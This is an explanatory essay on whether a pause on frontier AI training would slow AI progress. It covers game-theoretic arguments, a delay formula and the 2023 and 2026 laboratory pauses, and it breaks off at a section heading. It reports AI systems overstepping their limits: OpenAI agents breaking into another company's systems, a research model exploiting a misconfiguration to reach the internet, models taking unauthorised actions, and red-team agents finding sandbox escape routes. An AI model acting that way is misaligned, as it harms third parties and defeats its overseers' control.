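# Would a moratorium on frontier AI training slow AI development?

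## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

A moratorium on frontier AI training, or a pause, is a temporary halt to training AI models above a stated level. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, so a moratorium would not affect most AI, such as spam filters, chatbots already on sale, and small models in university departments. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when an open letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It came back in June 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in its essay *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were saying that development needs to slow, according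 to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel.

Critics of a moratorium have argued from the start that developers with money would keep training, openly or in secret. On this view, AI would arrive on schedule anyway, and a pause could change only who gets there first and how much the public knows about it. This objection is mostly a claim about quantities that someone judging a particular proposal can estimate, though people usually present it as a point about human nature.

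### How developers build a frontier model

Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually takes the most computing. A neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, processes a very large body of text and predicts each next fragment. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly better. Developers measure this work, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at about six FLOP per parameter per fragment of text, so a network of 100 billion parameters that processes 10 trillion fragments takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A moratorium can use a number like this as the limit on training.

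After pretraining, a model can continue text but does little else reliably. In post-training, people make it useful by showing it good answers or having it attempt tasks whose results a program can check, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or have it do work.

Algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that reach the same capability with less compute, can also weaken a moratorium that sets a fixed compute ceiling. If a new method halves the compute that a given capability needs, a developer can stay under the ceiling while training a model that would have exceeded it a year before.

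Inference also matters more than it did in 2023, because laboratories now use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. These are the company's figures about its own product, and it warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. A rule that stopped only training would still let people use existing models to write code and test ideas.

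### Four scopes

A moratorium can bind one company, several companies, one country or several countries, and people arguing about whether "a pause" works often switch between these. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, asked the open letter's signatories four sceptical questions. The second commenter under his post objected that a halt imposed in the United States would not apply to China and would give it a six-month head start. Aaronson replied that he had read the letter as addressed mainly to OpenAI, perhaps Google, and only secondarily to governments. He and the commenter were therefore discussing different proposals, which would exempt different developers.

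A company can pause on its own without anyone's consent, but the pause doesn't bind other developers. Anthropic calls this kind of pause "achievable immediately" but expects it to do little more than put a different developer in the lead.

An agreement among several companies can cover most of the frontier, at least if the leaders join. But it raises a problem under competition law, because an agreement among rivals to hold back a product looks like a cartel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US government to grant the laboratories antitrust waivers. In a written response to Amodei's essay, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian laboratory Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned firms from one country would be writing the rules for everybody, The Times of Israel reports.

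National law also binds companies that would have refused a voluntary pause. It doesn't bind foreign developers, and most of the worry about China concerns this gap. Henry Kautz, commenting on Aaronson's post, predicted years of "crushing defunding" of American and European research while China charged ahead. Another commenter pointed out that the US government had already barred Nvidia from exporting its best chips to China, which means that a country under a moratorium has some influence over how fast developers elsewhere can go.

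An agreement between several countries would leave the fewest developers outside, but it is the hardest to get. Anthropic says a meaningful agreement would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same terms and be able to check one another. The terms would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Such an agreement need not mean a full stop. According to The Times of Israel, Amodei ranks the options from easiest to hardest: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, tests before release, a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves, and a general pacing or pause.

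### Three claims in one

Eric S. Raymond, a programmer known for his writing on open-source software, gave an early and unusually complete statement of the objection. He posted it as a comment on Aaronson's blog and then, slightly revised, on the forum LessWrong as *Against an AI Research Moratorium* (2023). He argues that the planet is full of groups competing for power, and that each can join a moratorium, refuse it publicly, or "stealth-defect" by announcing that it has stopped while carrying on. In his view, calling for a moratorium means asking every group to lose power relative to those that cheat, and he expects a covert arms race among the most secretive and paranoid groups.

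The argument consists of three claims: developers with large research budgets would continue their work under a moratorium, AI development would therefore not slow, and the moratorium would therefore change only the order of the leading developers and what the public can see.

Raymond slightly weakened his claim between its two versions. In the blog comment, he said a moratorium would not slow AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most mental work). On LessWrong, he wrote instead that "it is doubtful development would even slow down much", because many of the groups can sustain large budgets out of past success. We need to measure the difference between no slowdown and a small one.

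People sometimes cite Anthropic for the same view. In its essay, Anthropic writes that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" and describes the incentive to defect quietly as enormous. This supports the claims that somebody would continue and that the order of developers might change. But Anthropic does not say that AI would fail to slow. It worries instead that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up, which makes sense only if the leaders lose time.

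The weak step in the argument is from "rich developers would go on" to "AI would not slow". If some developers broke the moratorium, the frontier would keep advancing at its old pace only if they included the current leaders, were already level with them, or sped up enough to catch up. A large budget alone doesn't establish any of these conditions.

### Would the rich developers go on?

Raymond calls them "power-seekers", which is hard to check as a description of character but easier to check as a claim about incentives. On that reading, revenue, investors and rivalry between states should each make it harder for companies to stop, and companies under that pressure should drop restraint that puts them at a disadvantage when a competitor gets close.

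The leading firms can raise plenty of money, so Raymond's premise about resources looks sound for them. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June 2026, around the time the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for an industry-wide pause. A valuation is not a research budget, but at that price a one percent stake is worth close to $10 billion. Such valuations also make stopping harder, since investors who pay these prices presumably expect better models.

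Anthropic's conduct fits the prediction about competitors. In 2023 it promised to halt work that might be dangerous. In early 2026 it loosened the promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a rival, as Bloomberg reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The company explained that policy had shifted from safety toward competitiveness and growth. Rivalry between states also discourages a pause. The White House does not want to lose its edge over China, and The Times of Israel lists President Trump's resistance among the obstacles to any coordinated slowdown.

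According to the same report, however, OpenAI said it was holding off on going public that year while it continued its safety work. A firm that only pursued advantage would have little reason to delay raising money, though this is the company's own account of its motives, and postponing a share sale is a much smaller step than halting training. Incentives this large make it likely that some developer would continue training, but they don't show that every developer would.

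Raymond thinks game theory settles the question, and calls a moratorium a faulty idea "regardless of what probability we assign to AI catastrophe". A few months earlier, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had worked through similar games in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), and in hers the result depends almost entirely on that probability. In the simplest version, two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, but one who builds alone also takes ten from the other, so building is always the better choice. Grace then adds a chance, p, that any building at all leads to a disaster in which each player loses ten.

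A lone builder can now expect 9 − 20p, compared with zero if both hold back, so building first is better only if p is below 0.45. If the other player builds anyway, joining in yields −1 − 10p and staying out yields −10, so joining is better until p reaches 0.9. Between those values, the best move is to copy the other player. Grace gives the case p = 0.5, and the two thresholds follow from her payoffs, though she says the numbers are made up. Even so, a mutual halt can be stable in theory if the players think the danger is serious and can see what the others do. Anthropic says it expects it would pause if others near the frontier verifiably did, which is what a player in that middle range would say.

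Raymond could reasonably reply that the p that matters is each builder's own estimate. People who think the danger is small will build, and a moratorium leaves the field to them. A commenter under *Against an AI Research Moratorium* compared this to a crowd pushing a bus toward a precipice hidden in fog, with $10,000 for every centimetre and most of the pushers doubting that the precipice exists. One person is enough to keep the bus moving. But even this commenter, who was not optimistic about pauses, thought the bus would go over "just a bit later" if the others stopped.

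### Counting the delay

Another early reply to Raymond argued that if the three leading laboratories stopped and a fourth developed AGI in secret, AGI would be delayed by the three laboratories' lead over the fourth, plus whatever time the fourth lost by having to hide. AI development would therefore slow even if Raymond is right that someone would cheat and run a covert programme, provided the leading laboratories kept their word.

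Grace makes a similar argument about futility. She suspects that some people treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they see no value in a halt that cannot last forever or a rule that cannot stop every project. She answers that real effects are finite, though she adds that her diagnosis may be unfair. Her notes quote some of the pessimists, whose words support her point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that, unless development efforts effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important capability that some possible technology offers, but it does not specify when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, says that if the most careful laboratories backed off, Facebook's would destroy the world "a year(?) later" instead, which would still be a delay.

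"Futile" can mean here either that a moratorium would not delay AI development or that the delay would not help. Yudkowsky means the second, that a year would not save anyone. Grace disputes that too, arguing that each year brings more safety research and that politics and public opinion can shift quickly, as they did over the pandemic in February 2020. The value of a delay depends on how it is used, but whether there would be any delay can be worked out with arithmetic.

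The arithmetic that follows is this text's own and comes from none of the works above. It uses five quantities:

- T is the length of the pause in months.
- L, the lead, is how many months the best developer outside the moratorium is behind the best one inside when the pause begins.
- c, the pace kept, is the share of its normal speed that the paused developer keeps up, by permitted work or by cheating.
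- s, the rival pace, is the speed of the best outsider as a share of the frontier's normal speed.
- D, the delay, is how many months later the frontier is when the pause ends than it would have been without one.

Measure progress in months of normal frontier progress and set the leader's position on the first day of the pause at zero. After T months the best developer inside has reached cT, while the best one outside, which started L months back, has reached sT − L. The frontier is the higher of the two, and without a pause it would have stood at T, so the delay is

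**D = T − max(cT, sT − L)**

This quantity is also the smaller of (1 − c)T and L + (1 − s)T. The first is the progress that the insiders give up. The second, which is the LessWrong reply written as a formula, is the lead plus the progress the outsider loses by working more slowly than normal.

The moratorium causes no delay only if c equals 1, meaning it binds nobody who matters, or s is at least 1 + L/T. If the rival is four months behind and the pause lasts twelve months, the rival must run at least a third faster than the frontier's normal speed for the whole year. If it ran faster than that, the pause would speed up AI development. The rival leads at the end if sT − L is greater than cT. The figures below are invented, and all assume a twelve-month pause.

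| Case | L | c | s | Best inside | Best outside | Delay D | Ahead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rival | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 months | Paused developer |
| Close rival | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 months | Rival |
| Close rival, slowed by secrecy | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 7 months | Rival |
| Rival level from the start | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 12 | None | Rival |
| Close rival that speeds up by a third | 4 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 3 | 12 | None | Rival |
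| Leader cheats and loses nothing | 4 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 8 | None | Paused developer |

In the second row, the lead changes hands, as Raymond and Anthropic expect, but the frontier still ends up four months late, which is a problem for the objection. A rival that starts L months behind and moves at normal speed or slower can take the lead only once the frontier has been delayed by at least L months. "It would merely change who leads" and "it would not slow AI" can therefore both be true only if the rivals start about level, or if the outsider speeds up because the others have stopped. It might speed up, since customers, staff and chips could move to it and it might train on the paused leader's outputs. It might also slow down if it had been relying on research that the leaders published.

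By the same formula, if the outsider continues at exactly its normal speed, the delay D can't exceed the lead L, however long the pause lasts. A company two months ahead that stops alone for two years delays the frontier by at most two months and loses its lead. Anthropic's revised promise to pause only if it has a significant lead looks self-serving, but that is also the case in which a lone pause would do some good.

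Raymond's case for openness creates a difficulty for his argument. He prefers openness to a moratorium partly because, in his experience, secret development tends to go slower and make more lasting mistakes. If he is right, secret developers have an s or a c below 1, and his cheats lose time as well. Critics pressed him on how much his hopes for openness rested on the word "might", and he agreed that a lot depended on it, in a reply on the LessWrong page *All of Eric Raymond's Comments + Replies*.

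The formula omits at least two important things. First, it treats normal speed as constant, but the speed has been changing. Anthropic says that the length of task AI models can reliably complete was doubling every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. A six-month delay therefore corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in task length at the old rate and about 2.8 at the new one. If models do more of the work of building their successors, a developer that continues training could also speed up during the pause, and a single value of s for the whole period would understate its progress. Second, the formula ignores what happens after the pause. D is the delay on the day the pause ends, and developers who accumulated chips and untried methods during the pause may make up some of that time.

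## What AI laboratories did when asked to pause and when they chose to

Knowing whether rich developers stop at all helps in choosing a value for c, the pace that a paused developer keeps up in the delay formula. For three years the main evidence was that the laboratories had turned down the open letter of March 2023. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their own work more than once, although no law required it and their rivals kept working.

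### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter. The signatories wanted the six-month pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers. If the companies didn't act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 500 technologists and business leaders, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by March 29, according to Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023). The letter's organiser, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the count had passed 30,000 a year later.

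None of the leading laboratories paused. Aguirre thought they had, if anything, sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure to train larger models. Gizmodo compared the letter to a starting gun, which fairly describes the six months that followed. But there is little reason to think the letter caused the rush, as the comparison hints, because ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and investment was already under way.

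It is unclear what the laboratories would have given up by agreeing. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the letter's main target, told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He added that it was doing other work building on GPT-4 that also raised safety questions. The letter's terms would have allowed that work.

The signatories gave no compute figure for "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, has since estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates that the well-known models released during the six months, such as Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all took less. It puts Google's Gemini Ultra higher, at roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At least part of that training run probably fell inside the six months,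 since Google said in May 2023 that Gemini was in training and announced the finished model that December.

A pause on the letter's terms might therefore have delayed one Google model by some months and OpenAI very little. This supports the sceptics, though not for the reason Raymond gives. A short moratorium that caps training at the level of the current best model can fall in a period when the leader had no plans to exceed the cap. In the formula, c is then close to 1 even though nobody has cheated.

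As far as outsiders can tell, Musk kept to the terms of the letter he signed while building a company to compete at the frontier. He incorporated xAI in the same month that he signed the letter and announced it in July. This resembles Raymond's stealth defection, but xAI did not release its first model, Grok-1, until November, and the company itself ranked it below GPT-4. A moratorium that covers only training runs above a threshold would still let people build such companies.

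The refusal supports the claim that rich developers won't stop just because somebody asks them to. It is weaker evidence about an enforced moratorium, because a company that stopped in April 2023 could not have known whether the others had stopped too. In the middle range of Grace's game, where the best move is to copy the other player, nobody stops under those conditions, even if every player would prefer that they all stopped.

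Aguirre took the refusal as an argument for legislation. He wrote that the companies had shown their first commitment was to speed, so lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. Six months after the letter, in an interview for Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, he had cited China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow down releases when they want to. Slowing releases does not necessarily slow training, because a laboratory waiting for approval to sell a chatbot can keep training the next one. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the laboratory Inflection AI, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had damaged their standing with the developers they needed to persuade.

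### Promises with conditions

After 2023 the laboratories wrote their own rules for when they would stop. Anthropic's original pledge did not depend on its competitors. Its revised policy of February 2026 added the condition about a significant lead.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. Under it, OpenAI had committed to pausing development when a model reached the "Critical" level, to allow time for better safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But in 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, paraphrases this as a rule that if someone else cuts corners, "we might have to as well". Her version omits that OpenAI also said it would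 first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI itself would judge whether these conditions were met.

Clauses like these make sense for a company that would hold back only if its competitors did too. They also mean that restraint can end quickly, because if each laboratory's safeguards depend on the others', one careless release could lead several laboratories to loosen their rules.

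On August 14, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused work. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios noted that the split could put them on different release schedules.

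### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main halts to training that the two companies had made public by the beginning of December 2026.

| Developer and dates | What stopped | What went on | Rivals' releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer; largest run on hold until August 28 | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release; its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs, evaluations, work that met new security rules | Grok 4.6 (August 12) |
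| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; cybersecurity evaluations | Other training, model releases | Grok 4.6 (August 12) |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security testing, customers' use of released models | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22), Gemini 4 Argon (September 30) |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | Pretraining of its next model | Other research, model releases | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 17), Gemini 4 Neon (November 18) |

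#### OpenAI in July and August

OpenAI's first pause of the summer was small. The company had given some staff a model trained to work on long tasks, but it paused access after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

A bigger stop followed a security incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

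OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of the incident and partly because of early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Separately, it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller runs to check how the models behaved. When it published this account on August 18, that run was still on hold and a "significant number" of other jobs were waiting for their teams to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

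Fortune called this the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. The company more or less kept its promise about the Critical level, and even acted on preliminary evidence. But it kept the promise narrowly, because some training of Astra continued throughout, wherever the work met the new security requirements.

OpenAI now monitors its more capable models far more closely during training, and this monitoring will outlast the pause. The company estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. With a fixed amount of computing, OpenAI can therefore do about a sixth less of this work for as long as the monitoring runs. A two-week pause takes up only 4 percent of a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the monitoring covers inference and not all of a laboratory's computing, but a permanent safeguard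 may well slow a developer more than the pause during which it was installed.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after announcing the pause. Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable, but adds that OpenAI released the model even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe.

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning can hardly explain why GPT-6 Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, because OpenAI's previous model trailed by the same margin. The index, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines a range of evaluations. The firm's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model scored 61, the same as its predecessor and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the most intelligent in the world and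 cited near-perfect scores on several difficult tests.

This matters for the delay formula because, if Anthropic was ahead, a pause by OpenAI alone could not have delayed the frontier, even if it slowed OpenAI's own research. A public index can't settle who was ahead, because both companies had unreleased models, but it raises enough doubt to make August a poor test of whether a leader's pause slows AI. No other company visibly exploited the pause either. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released Grok 4.6 on August 12, but it claimed only to have matched models that OpenAI and Anthropic already had, according to 9to5Mac.

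#### OpenAI in September and October

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India quoted the statement that month. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

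The wording leaves some doubt about how much stopped. If "with tool-use" applies to all three items, pretraining could have continued, because it involves no tools. The announcement that ended the pause gives this reading some support, because it didn't mention pretraining. OpenAI said that it had "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But perhaps no pretraining was under way.

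During the eleven-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including routes to the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. OpenAI disclosed the restart about three weeks later, on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

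Two rivals released strong models during OpenAI's eleven-day pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and on September 30 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which matched GPT-6 Astra on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A frontier model takes months to build, so both must have been nearly finished when OpenAI stopped, and the timing of their releases looks like coincidence rather than a response to the pause.

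OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal. On November 17 the company instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as its new frontier model.

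OpenAI's customers therefore waited roughly two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new top model, depending on when in October the company had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. They may also have received a better model than they would have had in October. OpenAI evidently went on developing the successor, so its decision not to release Astra was not a decision to stop training.

#### Anthropic's summer pauses

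At the end of August, the public learned that Anthropic had also paused some of its work. After three security incidents of its own, which it had disclosed in July, the company suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house ones. It also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises a kind of task, so a company can switch off the dangerous ones and keep using the rest. By the time Anthropic published its account, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

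The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Some pretraining researchers took on security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Halting new features hurts a company's standing with its customers even if training continues, and reassigning pretraining researchers presumably slowed the next model somewhat, though Anthropic gave no estimate.

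This disclosure came about two weeks after Anthropic had said that following its safeguards would make a pause unnecessary. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about pausing its most capable models and the disclosure was about pausing parts of their training and testing. But somebody comparing the two companies in mid-August would have wrongly concluded that only one had paused. Unannounced restraint makes the public record as unreliable as the secret defection that Raymond expects would.

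The pauses didn't visibly interrupt Anthropic's product releases. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in early September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Axios reported that both companies were taking measures such as slower releases and partial pauses, but that "neither is stopping".

#### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

The longest halt was Anthropic's. In an essay published on November 30, Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph on LessWrong. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks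 "very substantial" in a race where the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The waiting period does not apply to safety and security research.

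In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he still thinks "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He wants developers to slow down enough to manage the riskiest stretch. So Anthropic describes what it did as a delay within a race it means to stay in, and research other than the postponed run continued. Commenters under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks and chips on post-training anyway. One of them replied that faking a pause so publicly would be egregious and that somebody inside would probably expose it.

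The sharpest criticism comes from a software engineer's blog post, techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, which argues that Anthropic presented the same delay as a risk before its shares were on sale and as leadership afterwards. The post notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on October 26, in the prospectus for its share sale. The company told investors there that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

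This history makes the delay more credible, as the critic partly concedes. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties that a false statement in an essay mostly does not, so Anthropic probably did delay something. But only Anthropic knows the original date and whether it is keeping to the new one.

The timing also counts against the view that laboratories always drop restraint when a competitor gets close. Anthropic's lead was narrow, by Amodei's own account, when it decided on the delay some time before October 26, and the February policy did not oblige it to pause without a significant lead. Google took first place on the Intelligence Index two days after the prospectus came out, and Anthropic says it did not call off the delay then.

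Amodei's six weeks are the delay to the start of one training run. How much this slows frontier progress depends on how much of that progress comes from the work that continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

### Whether Google took the lead

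One argument against pausing is that whoever continues will take the lead. Google seems the natural example. It released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, and one of them reached first place.

That model was Gemini 4 Carbon. On October 28 it scored 59 on a new version of the Intelligence Index, the highest of any model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google was offering it only to selected users, and it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on coding. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows Anthropic back in first place by November 17, with GPT-6.2 Astra second and Carbon behind them. Google's lead therefore lasted at most three weeks and probably less than two.

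The Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), gives the scores at that point as 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Carbon. A day later Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, entered in third place with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google's own announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, also put the model third on the index, just behind what the company called "larger, slower models".

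The dates are evidence against the idea that Google benefited from the pauses. When Carbon took first place, OpenAI had been training again for almost four weeks, and Anthropic had not yet reached the month in which it would have started pretraining. Anthropic then regained the lead during its own delay by releasing a model whose pretraining had finished earlier. Rankings reflect training decisions made months before. If the delay from November to January causes Anthropic to lose its lead, that should happen some time in 2027.

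Restraint may also have helped Google briefly take first place, because GPT-6.1 Astra might have scored higher than Carbon if OpenAI had released it in October as planned. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the shelved model would have done. Even if it would have beaten Carbon, Google took the lead because OpenAI held back a finished model, not because OpenAI stopped training.

Artificial Analysis revised its index several times that autumn, so GPT-6 Astra scored 61 at the beginning of September, 53 at the end of the month and 57 in November, although the model had not changed. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same version of the index. A gap of one or two points is also weak evidence of who leads, especially when companies wait months to release their best models.

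### What stopping cost

Both companies say that restraint set them back. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" in its August account. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up a significant part of its lead of several months. If so, the act of restraint that set a company back the most that year was again a delayed release, and a company can still use a model internally while withholding it from the public.

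Outsiders have some reason to discount these statements. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) argued in June, when Anthropic first said it wanted the option of a pause, that a halt in training is rather convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, because it can keep selling the models it already has. Investors also seemed untroubled. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so techtrenches.dev does not estimate how much of the rise came from the essay.

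The costs also reflect each company's freedom to choose what to stop and for how long, and to start again when it judged its safeguards good enough. A company with that freedom will tend to pause the work it can best spare, at a time that suits it. A law or treaty would bind developers at less convenient times, and the pressure to evade it would be greater than any OpenAI or Anthropic faced in 2026, so their good behaviour during a two-week halt is weak evidence of how they would behave in the tenth month of a moratorium.

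This evidence weakens Raymond's prediction. Developers with large budgets halted work they considered dangerous, at some loss to themselves and without waiting for their rivals, which we wouldn't expect if they sought only power. Raymond could answer that they gave up very little. The longest halt is about a quarter as long as the pause the signatories asked for in 2023, it covers only one stage of training, and the man who ordered it thinks a real pause would be a mistake. Both companies kept releasing frontier models throughout.

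Nobody has the comparison needed to measure how the halts affected the pace of AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and released its successor, which scored five points higher on the index, 75 days later. Eleven of those days fell within the September pause. Without the pause, the successor might have come out eleven days sooner, or on the same day if other work was holding up the release.

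## How much progress continues when large training runs stop

Nobody can observe how AI would have progressed in the autumn of 2026 without the halts, so estimates of c, the share of its normal pace that a paused developer keeps up, come mostly from models of AI progress. One estimate is about 94 percent for a developer that postpones pretraining for six weeks, while another is about 17 percent for a developer that loses nine tenths of its research compute. Much of the gap arises because losing most experiments slows research more than postponing one training run. But forecasters also disagree about whether AI research is limited mainly by compute or by good researchers, human or artificial. A moratorium should slow research more if compute is the main limit.

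### What a ban on large runs leaves open

Suppose a law forbids any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the leading laboratory has just finished a run of that size. The laboratory can't train a bigger model, but most of its researchers can continue their work the next day.

Much of that work consists of small experiments. Researchers usually test a new idea first by training small models of several sizes with and without the change, then estimate from the trend whether it would help a large model. Each of these runs may use a thousandth of the compute of the final run, so the ceiling doesn't affect them. The ideas that work let the laboratory get more out of the runs it is still allowed to do.

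A developer can also keep improving the models it already has. How much it can improve them depends on how the law counts compute. If the ceiling applies to each run separately, the developer can put the same pretrained model through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, but if it applies to a model's total training compute, a model already at the ceiling can't be trained further. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 during its own delay to pretraining, which suggests that a developer can keep releasing models based on finished pretraining for some months.

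A laboratory can also get more from an existing model by using more computing power for inference. It can let the model reason for longer before it answers, or run many copies on the same problem and keep the best result. It can then save the good answers as training data. Chips that no longer train models can run more of the AI assistants that help with research, although a ban on training keeps those assistants from getting much better.

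To close all these routes, a regulator would have to restrict how companies use their chips in general. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that simulates AI progress, includes one such rule among its proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. Even then, the group expects that companies might stockpile generated data for later training, and that their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. But with no frontier training and no experiments, c would be close to zero.

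### How laboratories divide their compute

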